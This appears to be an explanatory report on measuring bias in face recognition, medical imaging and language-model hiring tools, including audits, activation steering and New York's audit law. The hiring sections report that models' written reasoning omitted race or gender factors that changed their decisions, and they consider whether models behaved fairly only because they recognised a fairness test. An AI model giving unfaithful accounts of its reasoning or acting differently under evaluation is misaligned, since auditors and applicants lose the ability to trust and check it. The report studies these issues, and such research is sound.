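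Yesil (2026), in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals*, argues that looser federal certification of health software saves developers money but forces hospitals to set up their own vetting of medical AI. Large hospitals are well placed to repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison, because they hold the diagnoses and laboratory results as well as the scores. A smaller clinic might have too few patients in each group to tell a real difference from chance.

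## Face and X-ray datasets: counting who is in the training data

The hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had almost 12,000 annual records for Black patients, but the risk score still understated their needs because its label was wrong. In models that read images, too little data from one group is a more likely source of unfairness. For example, women's and men's chests look different on an X-ray, so a model trained on few women's X-rays may miss signs of disease in women. A head count, meaning the number and share of people from each group, can help reveal this kind of gap but misses several others.

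### An audit without the training data

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) examined two collections of face photos, IJB-A and Adience, that researchers used to test software. They labelled each person's skin as lighter or darker using a six-point dermatology scale, and found few darker-skinned people in either collection. So they built a more balanced test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

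In 2017 they ran three commercial gender classifiers on these portraits. The table shows the composition of the datasets and the share of each group that the classifiers misclassified.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Share of Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Share of the new test set | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |
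| Errors, Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Errors, Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Errors, IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The classifiers were 88% to 94% accurate overall, even though their error rates for darker-skinned women were high. Photo quality did not fully explain the gap. Among the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and poses, the classifiers still misclassified 24–36% of darker-skinned women and at most 1.6% of lighter-skinned men.

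The study did not prove that unbalanced training data caused the errors, though many people cite it as proof. The companies had not documented their training data, and IJB-A and Adience were public test collections. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested only that darker skin may be associated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were less common in the training data. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) goes further, describing the failure as "rooted in training data imbalance and evaluation practices".

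The shares in the table don't match the errors very well either. Adience has slightly fewer darker-skinned men than darker-skinned women, yet all three classifiers did much better on the men. If the companies' training data resembled Adience, something other than the number of people in each group must have contributed to that gap.

One possible cause of the gap in error rates is the cutoff between "female" and "male". A classifier that labels a face "female" only when the confidence score is very high will misclassify few men and many women. Face++ fits this pattern, with errors on 21.3% of women and 0.7% of men. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that customers could not adjust the cutoffs.

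### How face software performs now

The companies responded quickly. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, a 2019 follow-up audit found that they had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women.

Some other gender classifiers still do badly. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports a test of three classifiers on AI-generated faces. InsightFace and DeepFace were each right only 58.5% of the time on neutral portraits of Black women from the newer of two image generators, little better than chance. FairFace, whose developers trained it on photos balanced by race, was right at least 95.5% of the time for women of every race. Balanced training data may have helped, but the three tools also differ in other ways.

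Police mostly use a different kind of software, face recognition, which judges whether two photos show the same person. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such software for differences between groups. NIST (2019) found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. It also found that several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, perhaps because their developers had trained them on more East Asian faces.

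NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists underrepresentation in the training data as a possible cause of gaps in false positives, which occur even with good photos. False negatives depend more on problems with the photography, such as poor lighting of dark-skinned people, and a better mix of training data can't restore detail that the camera didn't record. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the gaps remained in NIST's September 2026 results.

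British police have used software with a gap of this size. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million photos taken in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 police photos. The next table shows how often, at one setting, a search for someone not in the database returned a match.

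| Person in the search photo | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The database contained about 30,000 photos of each sex in each of the three ethnic groups, so a surplus of Black women's photos can't explain the result. At a stricter setting, the false positives disappeared, but the software then found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

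Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using an old version of the software, and that its maker says upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. The Home Office has chosen a replacement that can run at settings with no significant variation between groups, and says trained staff check every match. But human checks can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches as of March 2026.

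### Changing the mix of women and men

Tests of finished software can measure a gap, but to learn whether the training data caused it, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, did this with chest X-rays:

1. Draw 48,568 images from a public collection, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. Keep the number of cases of each disease the same for both sexes.
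2. Train a neural network on these images to detect 14 diseases.
3. Test it separately on women and men.
4. Repeat the experiment with 20 different random splits of the data.

They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

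Models trained on only one sex did consistently worse on the other. With a mix of 25% and 75%, the average AUC for the smaller group was still significantly lower than with a balanced mix. The balanced model did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone. The pattern was the same for two other kinds of neural network and for a second collection of X-rays.

Cutting the images of women from about 24,000 to 12,000 made the model worse for women, but raising them from 24,000 to 48,000 did not significantly improve it. A developer with a dataset of this size could therefore balance it while making the model little or no worse for the larger group.

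However, the total was always 48,568 images, so the researchers replaced every image of a woman they removed with one of a man. The experiment doesn't show whether 12,000 images of women were too few or whether the 36,000 images of men led the model to rely more on features that work better for men. If the number matters, a hospital has to collect more images of women, but if the share matters, it could also give the existing ones more weight in training.

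Changing the share of Black participants did not narrow the error gap in the race-free kidney equation, which had no way to treat the two groups differently. An X-ray, however, contains visible signs of a patient's sex, so a neural network can learn how a disease looks in women and in men if its training data includes enough of both.

### Equal numbers with unequal labels

Larrazabal and colleagues made each disease equally common in both sexes, which is rare in real data. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* describes an experiment that varied how common a disease was in each sex. The researchers trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, from scans made with light and ultrasound. In some versions of the training data the disease was equally common in both sexes, in others it was two or five times as common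 in men, and in the most extreme version only men had it.

A model trained on such data can score well by recognising men instead of the disease, and it will then tend to miss the disease in women. This can happen even if the dataset contains as many women as men. A table showing how often each label occurs for each sex would reveal the problem, but a count of men and women would not.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, balanced the labels as well. They used two collections of everyday photos: COCO, whose labels name objects such as plates and skis, and imSitu, whose labels name actions such as cooking. They removed photos until each label appeared with about as many men as women, then trained models to predict the labels.

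To measure how strongly a model associated the labels with gender, they trained a second model to guess the gender of the person in a photo from the first model's outputs. They compared these guesses with guesses from the photo's true labels, after randomly changing enough of the labels to make them as inaccurate as the first model:

amplification = accuracy of guesses from the model's outputs − accuracy of guesses from equally inaccurate labels

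An amplification above zero means that the model's outputs reveal more about gender than random mistakes would explain.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Photos of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| Correct guesses from outputs | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Correct guesses from labels | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
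| Amplification (points) | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

After balancing, the labels predicted gender barely better than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The outputs still predicted it much better than random guessing, especially for imSitu, and amplification did not fall in either dataset.

Wang and colleagues think the cause is features that nobody labelled. Suppose children often appear in photos of cooking, so the model learns to treat a child as a sign of cooking. Now take 1,000 photos of men and 1,000 of women, none of them cooking, where 100 of the men and 300 of the women are with children. If the model wrongly predicts "cooking" for a fifth of the photos with children, it mislabels 20 men and 60 women, even though the cooking photos it learned from were balanced between men and women. A developer could balance the children too, but only after labelling them,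 and other unlabelled features would always remain.

The size of the amplification is less certain than its persistence. The second model received detailed scores when it predicted from outputs, but only yes-or-no answers when it predicted from labels. Scores carry more information, which could account for part of the difference. The same mismatch exists before and after balancing, so it doesn't explain why balancing failed to help. Amplification also differs from an error gap because it doesn't show which group the model is wrong about more often.

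Changing the training method worked better. While training the main model to predict the labels, Wang and colleagues penalized it whenever a second model could predict gender from its internal calculations. On the original data, this reduced amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points for COCO and from 20.47 to 6.63 for imSitu, with a small loss of accuracy. On the balanced data, it reduced amplification further, to 2.51 and 4.64 points, but the models were much less accurate because they had fewer training photos.

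### When more data from a group would miss the cause

Detailed labels can show whether a gap between groups comes from a shortage of people or from something else. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, Sony AI's collection of 10,318 photos for testing image models. Its labels cover age, ancestry, skin tone and pronouns, as well as hairstyle, pose, lighting and many other details.

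Three face recognition models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. Xiang and colleagues traced this to hairstyles, which varied more within that group. They suggest that a developer could make the model less sensitive to hairstyle instead of collecting more photos of women. Extra photos would probably help only if they showed the same people with different hair.

Which group is worse off can depend on the dataset. Models that detect people in photos did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but better on lighter-skinned people in another dataset, FACET. For one of these models, the main factor was how much of the person's body was visible. In FHIBE photos where most of the body was in view, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference between skin tones. Adding darker-skinned or lighter-skinned people to the training data would therefore be a poor remedy unless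 the new photos also showed people who were partly hidden.

How well past research represented a group doesn't reliably predict how well a model will work for that group. Medical studies have long included mostly men, but *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease detection* reports that a model for diagnosing the disease from brain scans worked better for women.

### Small groups are hard to check

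Developers often split one collection into training and test data, so a group that is rare in the training data is usually rare in the test data too. This leaves few examples of the group for training the model or for detecting that it performs poorly on them.

The standard error measures how far an observed error rate typically falls from the true one by chance. For a true error rate p and n independent images, it is:

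standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Suppose a test set has 950 images of one group and 50 of another, and the model's true error rate is 10% for both. The standard error of the observed rate is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 950), or about 1 percentage point, for the large group and about 4.2 points for the small one. The observed rate will usually be between 8% and 12% for the large group and between 2% and 18% for the small one.

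A developer might therefore see a gap where none exists or miss a real one. If the model's true error rate on the small group were 15%, a developer using a test of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. Halving the standard error requires four times as many images.

Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. FHIBE has 1,234 groups defined by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of 9 images each. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 39% chance of making no mistakes on 9 images. When Xiang and colleagues looked for the best- and worst-served groups, they considered only groups with at least ten people and required stronger evidence because they made many comparisons.

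Several photos of one person also give less information than the same number of photos of different people. The British police test included 60 Black women and measured the false positive rate using an average of about ten searches per volunteer. If the searches were all independent, the standard error of the 9.9% rate would be about 1.2 points. If each woman's photos always gave the same result, it would be about 3.9 points. Even then, the rate would be clearly higher than the 0.04% for white people, but a difference of a few points between two groups could be due to chance.

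### Missing and guessed group labels

All these checks depend on group labels. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets that record whether a dataset identifies groups, for example by age or gender, how it identifies them and how many people are in each. Data nutrition labels, modelled on the panels on food packaging, summarise a dataset in a short, standard format that can reveal problems such as missing groups.

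Developers often cannot answer such questions. In 2020 Larrazabal and colleagues found that most public collections of medical images comparable to theirs did not record each patient's sex. Xiang and colleagues found that only four of 27 image datasets used to study fairness mentioned people's consent. The datasets with the most detailed labels of bodies and objects had little demographic information, and none of it came from the people pictured.

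Missing labels can make a check misleading as well as incomplete. *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images* describes X-rays from several hospitals. Sex and age were missing for some patients at one hospital and most patients at another. A comparison of women and men in such data mainly reflects the hospitals with more complete records. If the hospital with missing records has older equipment or sicker patients, the comparison may leave out the model's worst errors.

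Researchers often fill in missing race or gender labels by guessing from people's photos. Even random mistakes in these guesses make a real gap in error rates between groups look smaller. Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of women and 5% of men, the groups are equally large, and the labeller gets the gender wrong in a random tenth of the photos. The observed error rates will be 18.5% and 6.5%, so the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 12.

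The test is less accurate if the people checking gender make the same mistakes as the model. CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text, often got people's gender wrong when their hairstyles didn't fit the stereotype. Suppose a model labels 10 of 100 women as men because they have short hair, and the person checking makes the same mistake about 6 of them. Those 6 would be counted as correctly classified men, and the test would show 4 errors among 94 women, a rate of about 4% instead of 10%.

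Buolamwini and Gebru also had to rely partly on appearance. They labelled the politicians' gender from names, titles and photos, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. This method was reasonable for public figures whose names and titles were known, but it would be less reliable for anonymous photos from the internet.

### Asking people for their photos and details

Asking people their ethnicity is more reliable. The volunteers in the British police test, who were actors, film extras and police cadets, stated their own ethnicity and consented to the use of their photos. The laboratory reused this 2022 dataset for the 2025 test.

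FHIBE does this on a larger scale, with 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants reported their own pronouns and ancestry, and they can withdraw their photos at any time without losing their pay. Sony AI collected pronouns instead of gender identity because people are more likely to make them public. It also asked about disability and pregnancy but published only the totals to protect privacy, so outside researchers can't use FHIBE to check whether a model works worse for disabled people.

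About 45% of FHIBE's photos come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania. In COCO, an estimated 3% come from Africa and 48% from North America. FHIBE doesn't match the population of the world or of any particular country, but it doesn't have to, because a test set needs enough people from each group to measure the errors, even if a group is rare among a model's users.

Such data are expensive. Sony AI paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photos and published just over a third of them. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total comes to roughly $74 per published photo, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project.

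Developers can afford this for a test set, but training a large image model takes far more photos. They will probably keep training on internet images, where they seldom know who is pictured, and use smaller datasets like FHIBE to test the models. The photos in FHIBE are also easier for models than many on the internet, because people tend to be centred and close to the camera. Models did better on FHIBE than on internet photos in many tasks, so a low error rate for a group in FHIBE may not hold in harder conditions.

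## Hiring: from word weights to language models

Developers of language models, like developers of image models trained on internet photos, know little about the people in their training data. Older hiring software was easier to inspect. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a tool for scoring job applicants because it marked women down. There were signs of this fault both in the penalties the tool had learned for particular words and in a simple count of men and women in its training data.

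### The penalty for "women's"

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) is based on accounts from five people who knew the project. From 2014, a team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars, and by 2015 the company had realised that it did not treat women and men alike for technical jobs. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

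The shortage of women in the data made such a penalty likely but not certain. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost bound to reproduce the existing workforce. It gives lower scores to résumés with features that were rare in that data. If the model had instead been trained to predict whether Amazon hired each applicant, and Amazon had hired women and men at the same rate, the small number of women would not by itself have produced a penalty.

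An invented example shows how the penalty could arise and why deleting a word does not remove it. Suppose women sent 15% of the past résumés but make up half of the candidates the tool now scores. "Women's" appears on 20% of women's résumés and on none of the men's, while "executed" appears on 10% of women's and 30% of men's. A simple model could weigh each word by how common it was in the past:

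weight = ln(share of past résumés with the word ÷ share of current résumés with the word)

| Word | Past résumés | Current résumés | Weight | Contribution to the gap (women − men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women's" | 3% | 10% | −1.20 | −0.24 |
| "executed" | 27% | 20% | +0.30 | −0.06 |

The last column shows each weight multiplied by the difference between the groups, as in the Austrian calculation. Deleting "women's" removes a gap of 0.24, but four verbs like "executed" would together produce an equal gap. A list of 50,000 terms could contain hundreds with such small effects, and none of them would look alarming.

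Amazon edited its models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models might still sort people in other discriminatory ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified candidates, and its results were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

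### Why a language model has no list of words

A language model has no single weight for "women's". It splits a résumé into words and pieces of words, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. The model's parameters, often billions of them, determine how each layer combines the lists. None of the parameters has a name, and the same one can affect how the model handles "women's", "Python" and every other word. A word's effect also depends on the text around it, so the same word may help one applicant and hurt another.

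The training data are just as hard to summarise. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) report in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* that Google's Gemma 3, a mid-sized model, learned from 12 trillion pieces of text. Nobody could count the women and men in so much text, and most developers keep their training data secret. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 language models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, and only the Olmo 3 family had fully open training data.

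Researchers can still estimate something like a feature weight from the outside. Wang and colleagues invented candidates for 177 occupations, stated each one's qualifications, sex, race and any disability, and fitted a regression to the models' hiring decisions. For models that had finished their training, the pooled weights were:

| Trait | Weight | Effect on the chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
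| Woman | +0.119 | 13% more often than an identical man |
| Black | +0.079 | 8% more often than an identical white candidate |
| Disabled | −0.066 | 6% less often than an identical non-disabled candidate |

The advantage for women was about as large as the advantage from an extra year of education. But these weights summarise how the models answered one set of questions, and a language model may respond differently when an employer changes the wording. Amazon's weights were part of the model itself, so they applied to every résumé it scored.

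### The same résumé with another name

The most common way to test a language model for unfairness in hiring is to change only the name on a résumé, much as the journalists in Rotterdam changed one trait for everyone. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this test to check whether models that pass simple tests still treat people equally in more realistic ones.

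The researchers gave 111 information technology résumés names associated with Black or white men or women, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four warnings against discrimination. They then added details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, location and description of its company culture. The table shows how much more often the models chose Black candidates.

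| What the prompt contained | Models | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instructions | Four open models | About 2 points or less |
| Meta's details | Mistral Small 24B | 11 points |
| Meta's details | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6–9 points |
| Meta's details, with reasoning before the answer | Commercial models | No measurable gap |
| The same, but accepting only the top 10% | Commercial models | The gap returned |

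The largest gap was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it, and they did not find the cause.

Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, the résumés had no names but ended with a line mentioning an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges may differ in prestige or academic focus as well as race, so this test isolates the effect of race less well than changing a name does.

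Language models can also write out their reasoning, but as a local explanation it can omit factors that changed the decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. They found no mention of either in the model's reasoning, which contained ordinary comments about qualifications.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automated the search for such omissions. A language model suggests attributes that might matter, and software rewrites each application with and without them. The software reports an attribute if it significantly affects the decisions but the reasoning cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. In hiring tests on seven models, the method found several advantages of about 3 to 5 points for women and Black candidates. One model also favoured Spanish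 speakers by 4 points. Spanish could be a proxy for ethnicity or a useful skill, so a person still has to judge whether such a preference is unfair.

### Newer models, and other questions to ask them

The direction of the racial gap has changed over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applications that differed only in name. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose white candidates 2.12 points more often than Black ones. The 13 later models, from eight developers, either showed no significant gap or favoured Black candidates by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only 2023 model tested, so its result is weak evidence about models from that year in general.

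Wang and colleagues trace the newer pattern to alignment, the stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and social norms. In the ten models they compared before and after this stage, the advantage for women grew by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The changes are smaller than these percentages suggest, because the models had hardly responded to anything before alignment. The weights on qualifications also grew by 235–352%, so race and gender gained some influence relative to qualifications, while disability lost some.

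Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report the most recent test of hiring decisions in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, changing the names on applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, easily small enough to be chance.

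The models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared applications that differed only in the name side by side, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they usually called it a test of fairness or bias. But they also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. The researchers therefore disguised other tests by mixing stronger and weaker applications. The models then volunteered that the request was a fairness test only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant gap.

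This is good evidence about simple prompts but weaker about employers' own systems, because Vohra and Ravikiran kept their prompts minimal, and the gaps Karvonen and Marks found appeared only when the prompts became more realistic. Vohra and Ravikiran also used only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision.

A model can also look fair on one question and unfair on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 1% to 3%. Most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' study chose women for interviews more often than men, so an employer who checked only interview decisions could miss a pay disadvantage for women.

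Names were only part of the cause of the salary gap. Keita and colleagues had also described the women with words such as "empathetic" and the men with words such as "decisive". When they used the same descriptions for both on 300 of the résumés, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of the four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert.

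### Finding race and gender inside a model

Changing names measures a model's decisions. Researchers with access to its internal numbers, called activations, can also look for a representation of race or gender and remove it. Karvonen and Marks did this with the four open models:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios about people from two groups, such as Black and white people.
2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, after some rescaling, is a direction in the space of activations.
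3. Measure how far each group's average lies along this direction, and find the midpoint.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move its activations to that midpoint and leave the rest of their content alone.

If v is a set of activations, u is the direction (with length 1), p is how far v lies along it and m is the midpoint, the new activations are:

v′ = v − (p − m) × u

Suppose the averages are 6 for Black people and 2 for white people, so the midpoint is 4. A résumé at 5.5 moves down by 1.5, and one at 2.5 moves up by 1.5. Both end at 4, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them.

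The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The method also reduced the gap between candidates from different colleges, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction, so it had a broader effect than Amazon's deletion of individual words. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer could not use the method on a commercial model such as GPT-4o without the developer's help, and it covers only the groups for which someone has found a direction.

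Internal differences do not always lead to unequal decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann gave Gemma 3 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with names associated with Black or white people. The model approved both groups at similar rates, yet the average difference between its activations for the two groups grew through almost all of its layers. Adding this difference to the activations for approved white applicants could turn nearly all the approvals into refusals. The opposite change had much less effect on Black applicants. In another model, Qwen 2.5, this imbalance was reversed.

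Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that testing a model's decisions alone is not enough. But to make the model discriminate, they had to add between 5 and 40 times the average difference, far more than a change of name does. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model discriminates in ordinary use. A more practical danger is that later training could bring the bias out, since they made the model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters.

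The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can often name. These features are the closest thing a language model has to Amazon's list of terms, but the researchers could not trace the racial difference to particular ones.

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction more closely related to hiring by comparing activations for sentences from self-described experts and beginners. Adding this "expertise" direction raised one small model's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. They report that a person's race, gender and income affected how much expertise the models represented that person as having, even where the difficulty of the models' answers did not change. The evidence for race and gender is uncertain because, according to a note on the same results,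 the differences between those groups were not significant.

### Searching the training text

Because Olmo 3's training data is open, Wang and colleagues could search it for a source of the disability penalty. They used a language model to classify 110,295 examples from the safety part of Olmo 3's alignment data. About 4.6% mentioned disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, with 34% fewer for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race.

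This resembles a count of people in a photo collection, except that it counts what the text says about a group rather than who belongs to it. It offers a plausible explanation for the penalty, since a model that sees less text in favour of treating a group equally may be less likely to learn to do so. But three groups in one model family cannot show that the shortage of such text caused the penalty. To test that, someone would have to retrain Olmo 3 with more such text about disability, as Larrazabal and colleagues did when they changed the mix of X-rays.

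### Large contributions that change nothing

Many employers score applicants with simpler models whose SHAP values can be calculated. An auditor might use these values to look for unfair rejections by measuring how much of each score comes from protected attributes and their proxies. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) found that this method identifies the wrong people.

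Suppose an employer interviews everyone with at least 50 points:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 48 |
| Points lost through protected features | 12 | 4 |
| Their share of the size of all contributions | 40% | 10% |
| Score without the loss | 32 | 52 |
| Does the decision change? | No | Yes |

Protected features lowered candidate A's score more than candidate B's, but A would not have got an interview anyway. B was close to the cutoff and lost an interview because of the smaller deduction.

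Barach compared two ways of finding cases like B's in a model trained on the Adult income data. The share of the contributions had an AUC of 0.265, so it usually ranked a decision that had changed below one that had not. The second measure, which was the size of the change in score when the protected features were reset to the advantaged group's values, had an AUC of 0.963. That figure overstates how well the second measure works, because Barach used the same reset to define which decisions had changed. The first measure's poor result is more informative, though neither of the study's datasets came from hiring.

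Correcting the changed decisions raised women's selection rate from 8% of men's to 45%. The rest of the gap came from features such as education and working hours. An auditor can make the same comparison with a language model by changing a name, but has to guess which other words act as proxies.

### Explanations that differ between groups

Some organisations use language models to turn SHAP values into letters that ordinary people can understand. These letters can be unfair even if the decision was fair. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models explain unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law school. The models that made the decisions had not received protected attributes.

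Some explanations were wrong more often for one group. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini usually described it as a weakness. More women than men had that much experience. As a result, only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men, received letters that were right about whether the most important feature had helped or hurt them. A woman who trusted her letter might try to fix something that had helped her. The two most accurate language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no such gaps in accuracy.

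The models did treat groups differently in other ways. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew applicants' race, it told 38% of non-white law school applicants, but 12% of white ones, that protected attributes had played no part. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white cut the 38% to 10%. The letters had a word limit, and those with this disclaimer covered less of the applicant's record. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than girls, and changing a girl's label to "male" made her letter less positive too. Hiding the protected attributes removed most of these differences, but not the errors about work experience, which came from the employees' other features.

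### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a test of a tool's results, so it can apply to a language model as easily as to a list of word weights. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, the city has enforced the law since July 2023, and employers that use automated tools to evaluate candidates must commission an audit every year, publish a summary and give candidates at least ten business days' notice.

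The audit reports selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, along with an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The law does not require employers to publish feature weights or a summary of the training data, and it sets no minimum ratio.

This ratio would have shown whether Amazon's tool selected women less often than men, whichever words were responsible, even after Amazon deleted "women's". But the ratio can exaggerate or hide a gap, depending on how selective the employer is. A gap of 2 points gives a ratio of 0.96 if the rates are 50% and 48%, but 0.6 if they are 5% and 3%.

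An impact ratio of 1 does not rule out direct use of gender, since a bonus for female names could cancel a disadvantage from other features. Testing the model with changed names would reveal this, but the law does not require it. The ratios also leave out disability, the one trait in Wang and colleagues' study that lowered a candidate's chances.

Compliance appears to be poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's agency had found one. Even the higher figure may be too low, because outsiders cannot easily tell which employers use such tools. The law covers only tools that substantially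 assist or replace human judgement, so an employer that sees its software as a minor aid, as Amazon did, may publish nothing.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's agency has agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. In November 2026 the law firm WilmerHale, which published *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

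Lawsuits may test hiring software more thoroughly. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software most of the largest American companies use, must face claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Those claims are about how Workday's software treated real applicants, which researchers cannot learn by testing general-purpose language models with invented names.
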